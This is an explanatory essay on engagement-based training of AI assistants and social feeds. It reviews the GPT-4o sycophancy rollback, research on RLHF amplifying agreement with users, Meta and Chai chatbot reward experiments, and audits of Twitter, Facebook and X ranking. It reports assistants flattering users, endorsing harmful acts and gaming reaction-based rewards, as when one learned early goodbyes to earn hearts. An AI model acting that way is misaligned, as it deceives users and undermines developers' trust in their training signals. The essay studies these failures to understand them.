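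Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, which is the opposite of engagement-seeking. Training on the number of messages would have encouraged more questions, but training on hearts encouraged the assistant to end the conversation. This is a clear case of causal Goodhart, because a pleasant conversation leads to both the goodbye and the heart, but an early goodbye doesn't make the conversation more pleasant.

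The goodbyes probably produced few of the extra hearts, although they were the most conspicuous change. The aggressive version gave about 20,800 more replies containing "bye" per million than the baseline. If each of these was twice as likely as an average reply to earn a heart, together they added about 21 of the 280 extra hearts per million replies. Most of the rest presumably came from tone. The replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their length barely changed, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Penalising the word "bye" would therefore leave most of the effect in place.

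It is harder to say whether the warmer tone was itself a fault. It may benefit someone who wants company but not someone who wants a correct answer. Researchers define most rewards themselves, so they know roughly what a model is learning from them. Users define this one, as Han and colleagues point out, so the team had to read replies and run a sentiment classifier to work out what had changed.

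The reward model had closely predicted how often users gave hearts to earlier versions of the assistant. Han and colleagues therefore propose using it to block releases that users would like less, but only alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

The researchers also tested an objection to learning from users' reactions. An annotator compares two replies to the same prompt, but a user reacts to only one, so it is harder to tell whether the reply or the rest of the conversation prompted the reaction. The researchers took a public dataset of comparisons, discarded one reply from each pair, and trained a reward model on the rest. It was only about 3% less accurate at predicting people's choices than a model trained on the full pairs. Single reactions can reveal what people like almost as well as comparisons do, but neither kind of data shows whether what people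 like is good for them.

After comparing the weights, the team judged that the moderate version struck a good balance. It did not say goodbye repeatedly, but it used "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users quickly complained that the model flattered them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. According to OpenAI, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the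 previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blames too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives more detail about the update, which combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change was an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

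An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than a plain one on the primary reward and 3 points higher on predicted thumbs-up. If thumbs-up make up 20% of the total reward, flattery loses 0.2 points overall (0.8 × −1 + 0.2 × 3), so training still discourages it. Now suppose that memory of past conversations lets the assistant tailor its flattery, which raises the advantage in thumbs-up from 3 points to 5. Without the thumbs-up reward, this would make no difference to training. With it, flattery gains 0.2 points, and training starts to encourage it. Tests of either change alone would have found nothing wrong. (OpenAI says that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad increase.)

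OpenAI's checks before the release also failed to stop it. The model did well on the company's standard tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, even though its published guidelines for model behaviour discourage sycophancy. It gave the users' reactions priority over the testers' impressions.

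Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that users in the A/B test preferred this version's replies and were more likely to return to it daily. They also report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it was too eager to validate the user and keep the conversation going.

A version can win an A/B test and then provoke a backlash within days. One explanation is that an A/B test compares averages, so mild approval from most users can outweigh strong dislike from a few. The people who complained online may also not have been typical users. Praise may also lose its appeal once users compare responses and find that the assistant calls everyone's ideas brilliant.

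In its two accounts, OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would add sycophancy tests to the release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.
- It would revise how it collects and uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily.
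- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Neither account promises to stop training on thumbs-up.

### How far thumbs-up were to blame

OpenAI calls its diagnosis an "early assessment" and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer internal conclusion, that the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. To measure how much the thumbs-up reward contributed, OpenAI would have to train the same update with and without it and compare the results. It has not published such a comparison.

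The two accounts also describe the signal differently. The first says OpenAI regularly used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to teach its models, while the second says this update introduced the data as an additional reward. Both can be true if the company had previously used the data in some other way, but the difference makes it harder to tell what was new in April.

ChatGPT was also sycophantic before the update. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made it too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included the March version that OpenAI had just restored. Cheng and colleagues used an even older version of GPT-4o, from November 2024, to write replies for one of their experiments. They easily found disputes in which it told people they were in the right although Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong.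 A reward added in April 2025 could at most have strengthened this existing tendency.

### Why people reward agreement

Annotators can also teach a model to agree with users. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 comparisons from one of Anthropic's datasets. GPT-4 labelled how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and the researchers used these labels to predict which reply the annotator had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors. But annotators also favoured truthful replies, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

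In another experiment, the same researchers wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably for harder misconceptions.

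These raters were judging replies to somebody else, so they had no personal reason to enjoy the flattery. They also couldn't look anything up, and the replies that agreed were unusually persuasive because the researchers had selected each from 4,096 drafts. The raters probably preferred agreement partly because they had trouble telling who was right.

Users who rate their own conversations have a personal stake in them. The final version of the study by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in March 2026, covers three experiments with 2,405 participants. Participants rated replies that approved of their behaviour 9–15% higher in quality than replies that criticised it. In the two experiments for which the paper gives a percentage, they were also 13% more inclined to use the assistant again.

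In one of the three experiments, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants thought less of the replies attributed to an AI, but approval influenced their view of the dispute just as much. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% apologised or admitted fault after an approving reply, compared with 75% after a critical one.

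In the live-chat experiment, however, the critical assistant was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Many people would give such an assistant a lower rating even if they welcomed tactful disagreement. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral assistant, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore show that people prefer approval to condemnation, but not that they prefer flattery to balanced advice.

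A company's reward model may not match users' preferences exactly. In *Who's in Charge?*, users gave above-average approval to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, had the same preference. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit behaviour such as making a moral judgement on the user's behalf. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated 32 replies to each prompt, and the researchers used the reward model to select the best reply from samples of different sizes.

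Choosing from more replies barely changed the share of harmful ones. The reward model did not seem to favour harmful replies, as users' ratings had, but using it did not protect users from them either. The prompts were artificial and the AI classified the replies inconsistently, so the test could have missed a small effect in either direction.

### How training amplifies the preference

Even a modest preference for agreement can have a large effect once a company optimises for it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. They study the ideal result of reinforcement learning with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. In that case, training multiplies the probability of each reply by an amount proportional to e^(k × reward), where k is the optimisation pressure. For a prompt that contains a false belief, the replies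 can be split into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. Their result can then be written as:

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × M(agree) / M(correct)

M is the average of e^(k × reward), taken separately over the starting model's agreeing replies and its corrections. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1 point higher than every correction. An assistant that agreed with the mistake 30% of the time before training will agree 54% of the time at k = 1 and 76% at k = 2. An assistant confident enough of the facts to start at 1% is much less vulnerable and will reach only about 7% at k = 2.

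The average M gives extra weight to high scores, so a few exceptional replies can decide the outcome. Suppose that all corrections score 0, while nine in ten agreeing replies are clumsy and score −1, and the tenth is charming and scores 4. Agreeing replies average −0.5, less than corrections, and light training (k = 0.1) makes agreement slightly less common. But at k = 1, the odds of agreeing rise almost sixfold. A company that tested only light training would wrongly conclude that its reward discouraged sycophancy.

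Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on about 30–40% of the prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring reply from a larger number of drafts made agreement with the mistaken belief more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

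Earlier results from a real product were also mixed. In the 2023 study, Sharma and colleagues selected replies with Claude 2's reward model, and two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. But some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Sycophancy was already present when that stage began, so they concluded that earlier training had probably contributed too.

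Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that would prevent amplification. Whenever agreement would otherwise increase, the correction subtracts ln(M(agree)/M(correct))/k from the reward of every agreeing reply, which keeps the odds of agreement unchanged. But the developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and a model in training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

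They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. Someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to favour a reply that shares it, whereas an independent annotator may know better. The paper does not test this conjecture, but it is directly relevant to hearts and thumbs-up, which always come from the person who wrote the prompt. It also complicates Han and colleagues' case for learning from users. Users know more than annotators about what they need, but an assistant also has to correct them when they are wrong.

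### How the models compare

Cheng and colleagues measured sycophancy in 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. One test used 2,000 Reddit posts about personal disputes in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Another test used statements describing potentially harmful behaviour, such as lying or forging a signature. Of the replies that took a clear position, 47% endorsed the behaviour. The Decoder notes that even the least sycophantic model approved far more often than people did.

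The 51% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models had to choose between two verdicts and random guessing would have sided with the author half the time. A better test would describe the same dispute from the other person's side and check whether the model changed its verdict to favour that person. The second test, which included forging a signature, is stronger evidence because few people would need help to see that forgery is wrong.

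The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025 on models no newer than GPT-5, so the results can't be used to rank the assistants in use at the end of 2026. They do show that sycophancy was common across the industry and not limited to OpenAI's April update.

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, was less validating, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A team of psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found it better at detecting mental health problems. Some users complained that it was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI later let customers choose a friendlier personality. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

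## Social feeds ranked by engagement

Social media companies ranked posts by predicted reactions for years before anyone trained a chat assistant on users' heart reactions. Outsiders can study feeds more easily than chat assistants because they can compare what the algorithm shows a user with a chronological list of posts from the accounts that user follows.

### How a feed scores a post

When someone opens the app, the platform collects candidate posts and estimates how likely this person is to like each one, reply to it, share it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results:

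score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + w(share) × P(share) + …

A feed ranked by engagement scores each post using weighted predictions of how the user will respond, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that Twitter's algorithm used ten such predictions in April 2023, including whether the user would reply, retweet, watch a video or linger on a tweet for at least two minutes. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) cites code published in 2023 that gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

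Suppose a feed must show either a post explaining how to claim a tax refund or a post calling everyone who rents a home lazy.

| | Tax refund | Lazy renters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 12% | 4% |
| Chance of a reply | 0.5% | 2% |
| Score if a reply counts as 1 like | 0.125 | 0.060 |
| Score if a reply counts as 27 likes | 0.255 | 0.580 |

The provocative post ranks above the useful one when a reply counts for more than about 5.3 likes. This can happen even if every prediction in the table is exactly right, so the cause is the benefit gap. The formula gives a reply saying "this is nonsense" the same weight as one saying "thanks, that worked". A platform can subtract points for predicted complaints, but this helps only if enough annoyed users complain instead of arguing.

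Companies choose between versions of a ranking algorithm partly by running A/B tests that measure whether users keep coming back. A weight that looks arbitrary may therefore have been kept after many such tests.

### YouTube's successive signals

YouTube originally favoured videos that attracted clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 it shifted its emphasis to watch time, since a viewer who falls for a misleading thumbnail usually leaves quickly. This fixed the problem of misleading thumbnails, but watch time rewards padding and videos that people later regret watching. YouTube then began asking some viewers to rate videos they had watched, and trained a model to predict how other viewers would have answered.

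Milli and colleagues describe a workshop at which 18 experts on seven major platforms agreed that many platforms predict users' survey answers and use the predictions in ranking, and that this can improve user retention. But few users answer surveys, so survey answers are harder to predict than clicks, and engagement still dominates the rankings.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that he was changing his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more meaningful social interactions. In practice, the feed gave less weight to clicks and more to shares, comments and reactions. Adam Mosseri, who ran the feed, said the change would shift reach from news that people only read to news that they discussed and shared.

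According to internal documents that became public in 2021, the system assessed posts from publishers such as newspapers by predicting whether a user would reshare them and how much the user's friends would then react and comment. The user's own like carried no weight for its own sake. An argument among friends could therefore help a post as much as a pleasant conversation.

Publishers and politicians noticed the new algorithm's effects. The Wall Street Journal, which obtained the documents, reported in 2021 that the head of BuzzFeed had complained to Facebook about the success of divisive posts. The documents also described a Polish political party whose social media team estimated that the new algorithm had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Publishers and politicians have a reason to blame Facebook for their own choices, but they also closely track which posts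 reach the most people.

*Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) shows how a greater weight on sharing could promote extreme content even if publishers never adapted to it. In the paper's model, people read articles about a question with a true answer, such as how beneficial a vaccine is. Readers' opinions and articles' positions both follow bell curves centred on the truth. Readers can tell from a headline which side an article takes. Most prefer articles on their own side, and all are more likely to click on articles near the top of the ranking.

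After reading an article, a user may "highlight" it by liking or sharing it, but only if it is close to the user's own opinion. People with extreme opinions do this more often. In the simplest version of the model:

chance of highlighting an article close to one's own opinion = 1 − e^(−z²/2)

Here z is how many standard deviations the user's opinion is from the centre. The chance is 12% when z is 0.5, 39% when z is 1 and 86% when z is 2.

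Each click adds 1 to an article's popularity, and each highlight adds a further η (eta), a number the platform chooses. Suppose 2% of readers highlight a moderate article and 6% highlight an extreme one. If η is zero, both gain 1 point per click. If η is 100, the moderate article gains an average of 3 points per click and the extreme one gains 7. The extreme article then moves up the ranking, so moderate readers click on it more too.

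When Germano and colleagues raised η from 0 to 100 in a simulation, the average distance between the truth and the articles people clicked on rose from 2.4 to 3.6, and the gap between what the two sides read rose from 1.8 to 2.8. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a higher η increases total engagement, which gives the platform a reason to choose it. They propose taxing platforms on each highlight as a remedy.

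The harm depends on who highlights posts. If moderate people share as readily as extreme ones, a higher η brings readers closer to the truth, because most people's opinions are near it. Germano and colleagues think this may describe sport and entertainment, where Facebook data showed no extra sharing by people at the political extremes. The model also assumes that the truth lies in the middle of public opinion, and its results may change when the truth is far from there.

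They then looked for the predicted effect in surveys. In Italy, they used 26,558 responses from June 2017 to June 2018. Before Facebook's change, 36% of respondents placed themselves outside the centre, centre-left and centre-right. Afterwards, this share rose by about 5 percentage points more among people who used the internet to form political opinions than among those who did not. Affective polarisation, which combines warmth towards one's own party with dislike of others, also rose more among the internet users, by about 0.12 standard deviations. (The paper's text says 0.9, but its table gives an increase of 0.067 on a measure with a standard deviation of 0.57.)

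In the United States, the share of people calling themselves very liberal or very conservative rose by 4 to 7 percentage points more among Facebook users than among users of other social media, depending on the statistical controls.

These comparisons fit the model but are not conclusive. Italy held a general election in March 2018, and the campaign may have affected internet users differently from people who relied on television. Leaving out January to March made the estimates larger, but an election can continue to influence opinions after the vote. The Italian survey also didn't record who used Facebook. The American one did, but only in six rounds over three and a half years, so it offers little evidence on whether users and non-users were already diverging.

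### What ranking changes in the feed

Critics of engagement ranking often don't distinguish between three claims: that it changes what people see, that users would not choose the feed it produces, and that it changes what people believe. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

Milli and colleagues audited what Twitter showed people, working from outside the company, over two weeks in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users to install a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm chose for each user and covered the page so that the user couldn't read them yet. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each participant then answered questions about these roughly 20 tweets, in random order and without being told which feed each had come from.

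This design compares two feeds for the same person at the same time, so differences between them came from the ranking. That rules out a common objection to earlier studies, that people see angry posts because they follow angry accounts. The table gives the main differences, in standard deviations of the answers about the chronological feed.

| Measure | Algorithm compared with chronological feed |
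|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of own side | +0.08 |

Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Angry political tweets were common even without the algorithm. When GPT-4 labelled the tweets in place of the readers, the differences were in the same direction.

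The algorithm raised the other side's share of political tweets from 11% to 16% and barely changed the share from the user's own side, so it didn't confine people to views they agreed with.

Participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The audit also compared the whole algorithm with a chronological list, so it cannot show how much of the extra anger came from the weight on replies or any other single part.

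In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data to find out which accounts gained exposure from the algorithm. They matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter the previous autumn, appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these 376 people and in the algorithmic feeds of 179. The New York Times, the Associated Press, CNN, the Washington Post and BBC World were among the ten most widely shown accounts in the chronological feeds, but none of them was in the algorithm's top ten.

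Right-leaning accounts gained more exposure than left-leaning ones. This advantage disappeared once Efstratiou and colleagues accounted for how agitating an account's posts were, whether the account was verified, and whether Musk had replied to or retweeted it. These are correlations, and Musk may have replied to accounts that were already gaining exposure. Still, anyone who studied the feed to learn how to gain reach would have found a reason to post more agitating material.

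Writers' adaptation to the ranking makes its long-term effect hard to measure. If writers already post angrier tweets to rank higher, those tweets also appear in the chronological feed, so comparing the two feeds understates the effect. Users also follow accounts they found through the algorithm, and tweets from those accounts then appear in their chronological feeds.

Engagement data can also mislead researchers. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* (Bouchaud and colleagues, 2023) found that the algorithm reduced the visibility of tweets with no likes by 88%. But the researchers counted the likes weeks after the tweets appeared, and a tweet that few people see will get few likes whatever its quality.

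Even so, there is little reason to doubt that ranking changes what people see. Milli and colleagues found large differences using people's own feeds, and *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) lists other audits of X in which the algorithm amplified emotionally charged, toxic or low-credibility posts.

### Whether users would choose it

Milli and colleagues also asked participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed by 0.18 standard deviations.

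On this evidence, users prefer the engagement-ranked feed as a whole, so the claim that they would reject it is wrong. But the preference is very small for a product designed around each user's tastes, especially since Twitter's own tests found that the algorithm makes people spend more time on the platform. A company that looked only at time spent would have wrongly concluded that users also liked the political tweets the algorithm selected.

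As in any survey, some participants may have given the answer that sounded respectable. Others may have said they did not want to see a report of an atrocity because it was upsetting, even though they would want to know about the atrocity. The survey also made people consider every tweet, whereas they normally scroll past most of them.

To test a different signal, the researchers scored each tweet 1 if participants wanted more like it, −1 if they did not and 0 if they were indifferent, then built a new feed for each participant from the ten highest-scoring of the 20 or so tweets. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and hostility between political sides than the algorithm's feed, and more happiness.

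The improvement also made the feed more one-sided. Hostility fell almost entirely because the new feed removed attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Partisan content fell mainly because the feed had fewer tweets from the reader's opponents. Participants' views of the two sides after reading it did not differ significantly from those after reading the engagement feed.

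A small change to the method avoided most of this. Many tweets had equal scores, and the first version broke ties at random. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed contained much less hostility and did not increase exposure to the reader's own side.

Both versions had only about 20 tweets to choose from, half of which the engagement algorithm had selected. With a larger pool, the feed might have included civil tweets from the other side that users were glad to read. But the test was too generous in using each person's actual answers about those tweets. A platform would have to predict the answers from sparse surveys and would make mistakes.

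Stated preferences don't always favour one's own group. Milli and colleagues cite research by Agan and colleagues on Facebook, where ranking by engagement increased users' exposure to people of their own race or religion and ranking by stated preference reduced it. People may see racial favouritism as an impulse to resist but think it reasonable to avoid political opponents.

Epstein and colleagues used a less direct measure. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X ranked their personal values using a standard list of 19, including caring, tradition and security. A language model identified the values expressed in posts from the accounts they followed. The researchers estimated which values made a post more likely to appear in the algorithmic "For You" feed.

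They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The values in posts from followed accounts had an average correlation of 0.30 with users' own values. The values that the algorithm promoted had an average correlation of −0.15. This correlation was lower for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study it was slightly positive for Republicans. The algorithm promoted posts about tradition, following rules and the security of society, and demoted posts about caring and dependability.

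Replies may explain the mismatch. Users liked and reposted content that matched their values, but Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that conflicted with theirs. If the algorithm treats a reply as a strong sign of interest, it will show these users more of what they argue with, and they will reply again.

The evidence for this loop is thin. Epstein and colleagues recorded 961 reactions from 149 people, and only 6.8% of the reactions, about 65, were replies. They say the explanation still needs a causal test. Stanford's own summary, *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, states that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the paper found the opposite for likes and reposts, which were far more common than replies.

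People also don't always want to read about the values they hold. Someone who cares most about kindness may open X for football scores or news about crime. The study shows that the feed differs from what users say matters in life, which is weaker evidence against the feed than users saying directly that they don't want its posts. The answers about political tweets in the Twitter audit therefore remain the strongest evidence that users would choose differently.

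### Whether it changes beliefs

Participants in that audit felt slightly worse about their political opponents immediately after reading the tweets the algorithm selected. The largest experiments, which academics ran with Meta around the 2020 American election, suggest that such feelings mostly don't last.

In one experiment, Guess and colleagues moved some users of Facebook and Instagram to a chronological feed for up to three months. *A dynamical measure of algorithmically infused visibility* reports a dramatic reduction in the time these users spent on the platforms. According to Germano and colleagues, Facebook's algorithm had been showing people more like-minded sources and fewer moderate or mixed ones. Yet the change of feed had no significant effect on affective polarisation.

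Two related experiments had similar results. Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, which reduced clicks on partisan news but did not significantly change political attitudes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) reports that substantially reducing posts from politically like-minded sources also reduced participants' exposure to uncivil content and to sources that repeatedly posted misinformation, but did not measurably change their attitudes.

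*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* also found little short-term effect on political attitudes. Participants chose videos from recommendations that the researchers had adjusted, and the adjustments changed what they watched and for how long. Most participants watched five videos before the final survey, so the study can't rule out an effect from years of viewing. It also can't rule out an effect on a few susceptible people.

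In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithmic feed used X more and moved towards conservative positions on current issues. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

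Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that the algorithm changes whom people follow. Users who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, according to Nature Asia, and someone who returns to a chronological feed will still see posts from those accounts.

This could explain why the experiments on Facebook and Instagram found so little. Nearly everyone in them had used an algorithmic feed for years, so any effect of first exposure had already happened. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* makes the same point. But people on X had originally chosen their own feeds, and those who chose a chronological one may have differed in other ways from those who did not. Random assignment makes comparisons fair within each group but not between them.

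The two companies' results also conflict less than they first appear to. Bocconi University's *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics Right?* reports that the algorithm did not make people more likely to call themselves Republicans or increase their dislike of Democrats. Neither experiment, then, found an effect on affective polarisation. X's algorithm did change opinions about particular issues and events, which people probably hold less firmly than party loyalties.

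The experiment also cannot show that optimising for engagement caused the shift. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional news outlets, but this might be due to users' reactions, Musk's prominence on the platform or other features of the ranking. Testing the same algorithm with different weights on replies and likes would help to separate these causes, but only X could run that test on its live feed.

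The evidence suggests that an engagement-ranked feed can shift some political opinions when people first start using it, and that switching the ranking off months or years later does little to reverse this. All these experiments changed the feeds of a small fraction of users while everyone else kept posting to suit the usual algorithm, so they could not show what would happen if a platform changed its ranking for everyone and a party like the one in Poland no longer gained from negative posts.

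## Engagement-seeking and manipulative chatbots

Unlike a social feed, a chatbot writes its own side of the conversation, so training it to keep people talking may teach it what to say to someone who is about to leave. Companies have published results of engagement training on real users, but they measured little besides engagement. Researchers who looked for manipulation have mostly relied on simulations, in which one language model plays the user and another is trained to get its approval.

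### Chai's engagement training

Chai's app lets people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or figures from fiction. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained reward models on what users did after each reply. The chatbot drafted four replies, and the user saw the one that scored highest.

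One reward model predicted whether the user would send another message. Another predicted whether the user would accept the reply instead of pressing a button to get a different one. The third predicted whether both would happen. Chai tested each model on a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared these groups with one whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users returning on day 30 |
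|---|---|---|
| User sends another message | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most did the least to bring users back. The return figures have margins of error of about 4.5 percentage points each, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference between the first two rows, though it could explain the difference between the last two. People sometimes keep writing to correct a chatbot or argue with it, which would make length a weaker sign of satisfaction than it looks.

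Training on continued conversation is also flawed because it counts the last reply in every conversation as a failure, even if the user left happy or simply had to go. A polite goodbye will therefore usually score zero, while any reply that draws another message scores one. By contrast, Meta's assistant learned to say goodbye early when it was trained on users' heart reactions.

With more training data and other adjustments, Chai lengthened conversations by up to 70%. A reward model that predicted explicit four-star ratings lengthened them by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people talk longer to a chatbot they find captivating, and did not test whether longer conversations benefited users.

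### Meta's AI characters

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) gives a much more detailed account of engagement training. Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between January 2024 and April 2025, the company developed 15 versions of the language model behind these characters, starting from Llama 3.1. The public launch came in July 2024, after the seventh version.

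In each round, trained annotators chose the more engaging reply from each pair, and a reward model learned from their choices. Meta then trained the next version to imitate high-scoring replies and improved it further with reinforcement learning. After release, conversations with the new version supplied material for the next round.

The reward models went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to 23 September 2024 matched 57% of annotators' choices in the October batch of logged conversations. It matched 50% in live chats, which is no better than chance. Adding the October batch to the training data raised these figures to 72% and 64%.

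Meta tested new versions on real users in A/B tests that lasted seven days, usually with 10% of traffic for each version. It used two measures:

breadth = average share of days on which a user engaged, counting all users in the group

depth = total engagement / number of users who engaged at all

Someone who chats on three days out of seven contributes 3/7 to breadth. Depth leaves out people who never chat, so it can rise when casual users leave. Suppose 30 people send 10 messages each in a week and another 30 send 50 each, which gives a depth of 30 messages. If a new version drives away half of the casual users and changes nothing else, depth rises by 22%, to about 37 messages. Breadth would fall, which is a good reason to report both. (Nie and colleagues define the engagement in the second formula only as a total, which could mean messages, minutes or something else.)

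Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after launch improved both measures. The largest gains in a single test were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Some of the improvement came from new features. For example, breadth rose by 2.1% with version 10, which could send a picture without being asked but also included other changes.

### What went wrong with version 12

Before a release, Meta gave the old and new versions the same prompts and counted how often a reward model preferred the new version's reply. Successful versions typically won 50–65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% on prompts from users but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. In the A/B test, breadth was flat (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%.

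Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model could not judge reliably. They now treat a large difference between the two win rates as a warning and try to keep the win rate below 65%. Version 12 also used far more emoji than usual, but emoji can't be the whole explanation, because their use had also jumped in version 11, which raised depth by 18.2%.

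This failure is a clear example of the prediction gap because the reward model overestimated how much users would like version 12. It provides no evidence about the benefit gap. Nie and colleagues name well-being among the product's purposes, but they do not test whether engagement improves it.

Some of the changes probably helped users. For instance, characters broke their creators' instructions in 26.6% of test replies in version 2 and 5.8% in version 8. The engagement gains are harder to interpret, because someone who chats with a character five days a week instead of four may be having more fun or seeing less of their friends.

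### Four biases in users' reactions

Meta also trained models to predict users' own behaviour, including whether they would continue the conversation within 10 minutes or leave a thumbs-up. These two predictions broadly agreed with the main reward model about which versions were better. Nie and colleagues nevertheless found users' reactions unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning, because of four biases:

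- Users often ignore a clarifying question and save their thumbs-up for the final answer. The predictor therefore favours long answers over questions, even when a question would help.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common. The predictor learns to favour flattery and farewells.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. The predictor can do well by recognising the type of conversation without judging the reply.
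- Users' reactions partly reflect how the conversation was already going. The predictor gives too much weight to the mood of earlier messages and too little to the latest reply.

The third bias can make a poor predictor look accurate. Suppose 90% of reactions to romantic role-play are positive, compared with 50% for image requests, and the log contains equal numbers of each. A predictor that always guesses "positive" for romance and guesses at random for images will be right 70% of the time. Reinforcement learning on the predictor's scores could then reward an assistant for steering conversations towards romance.

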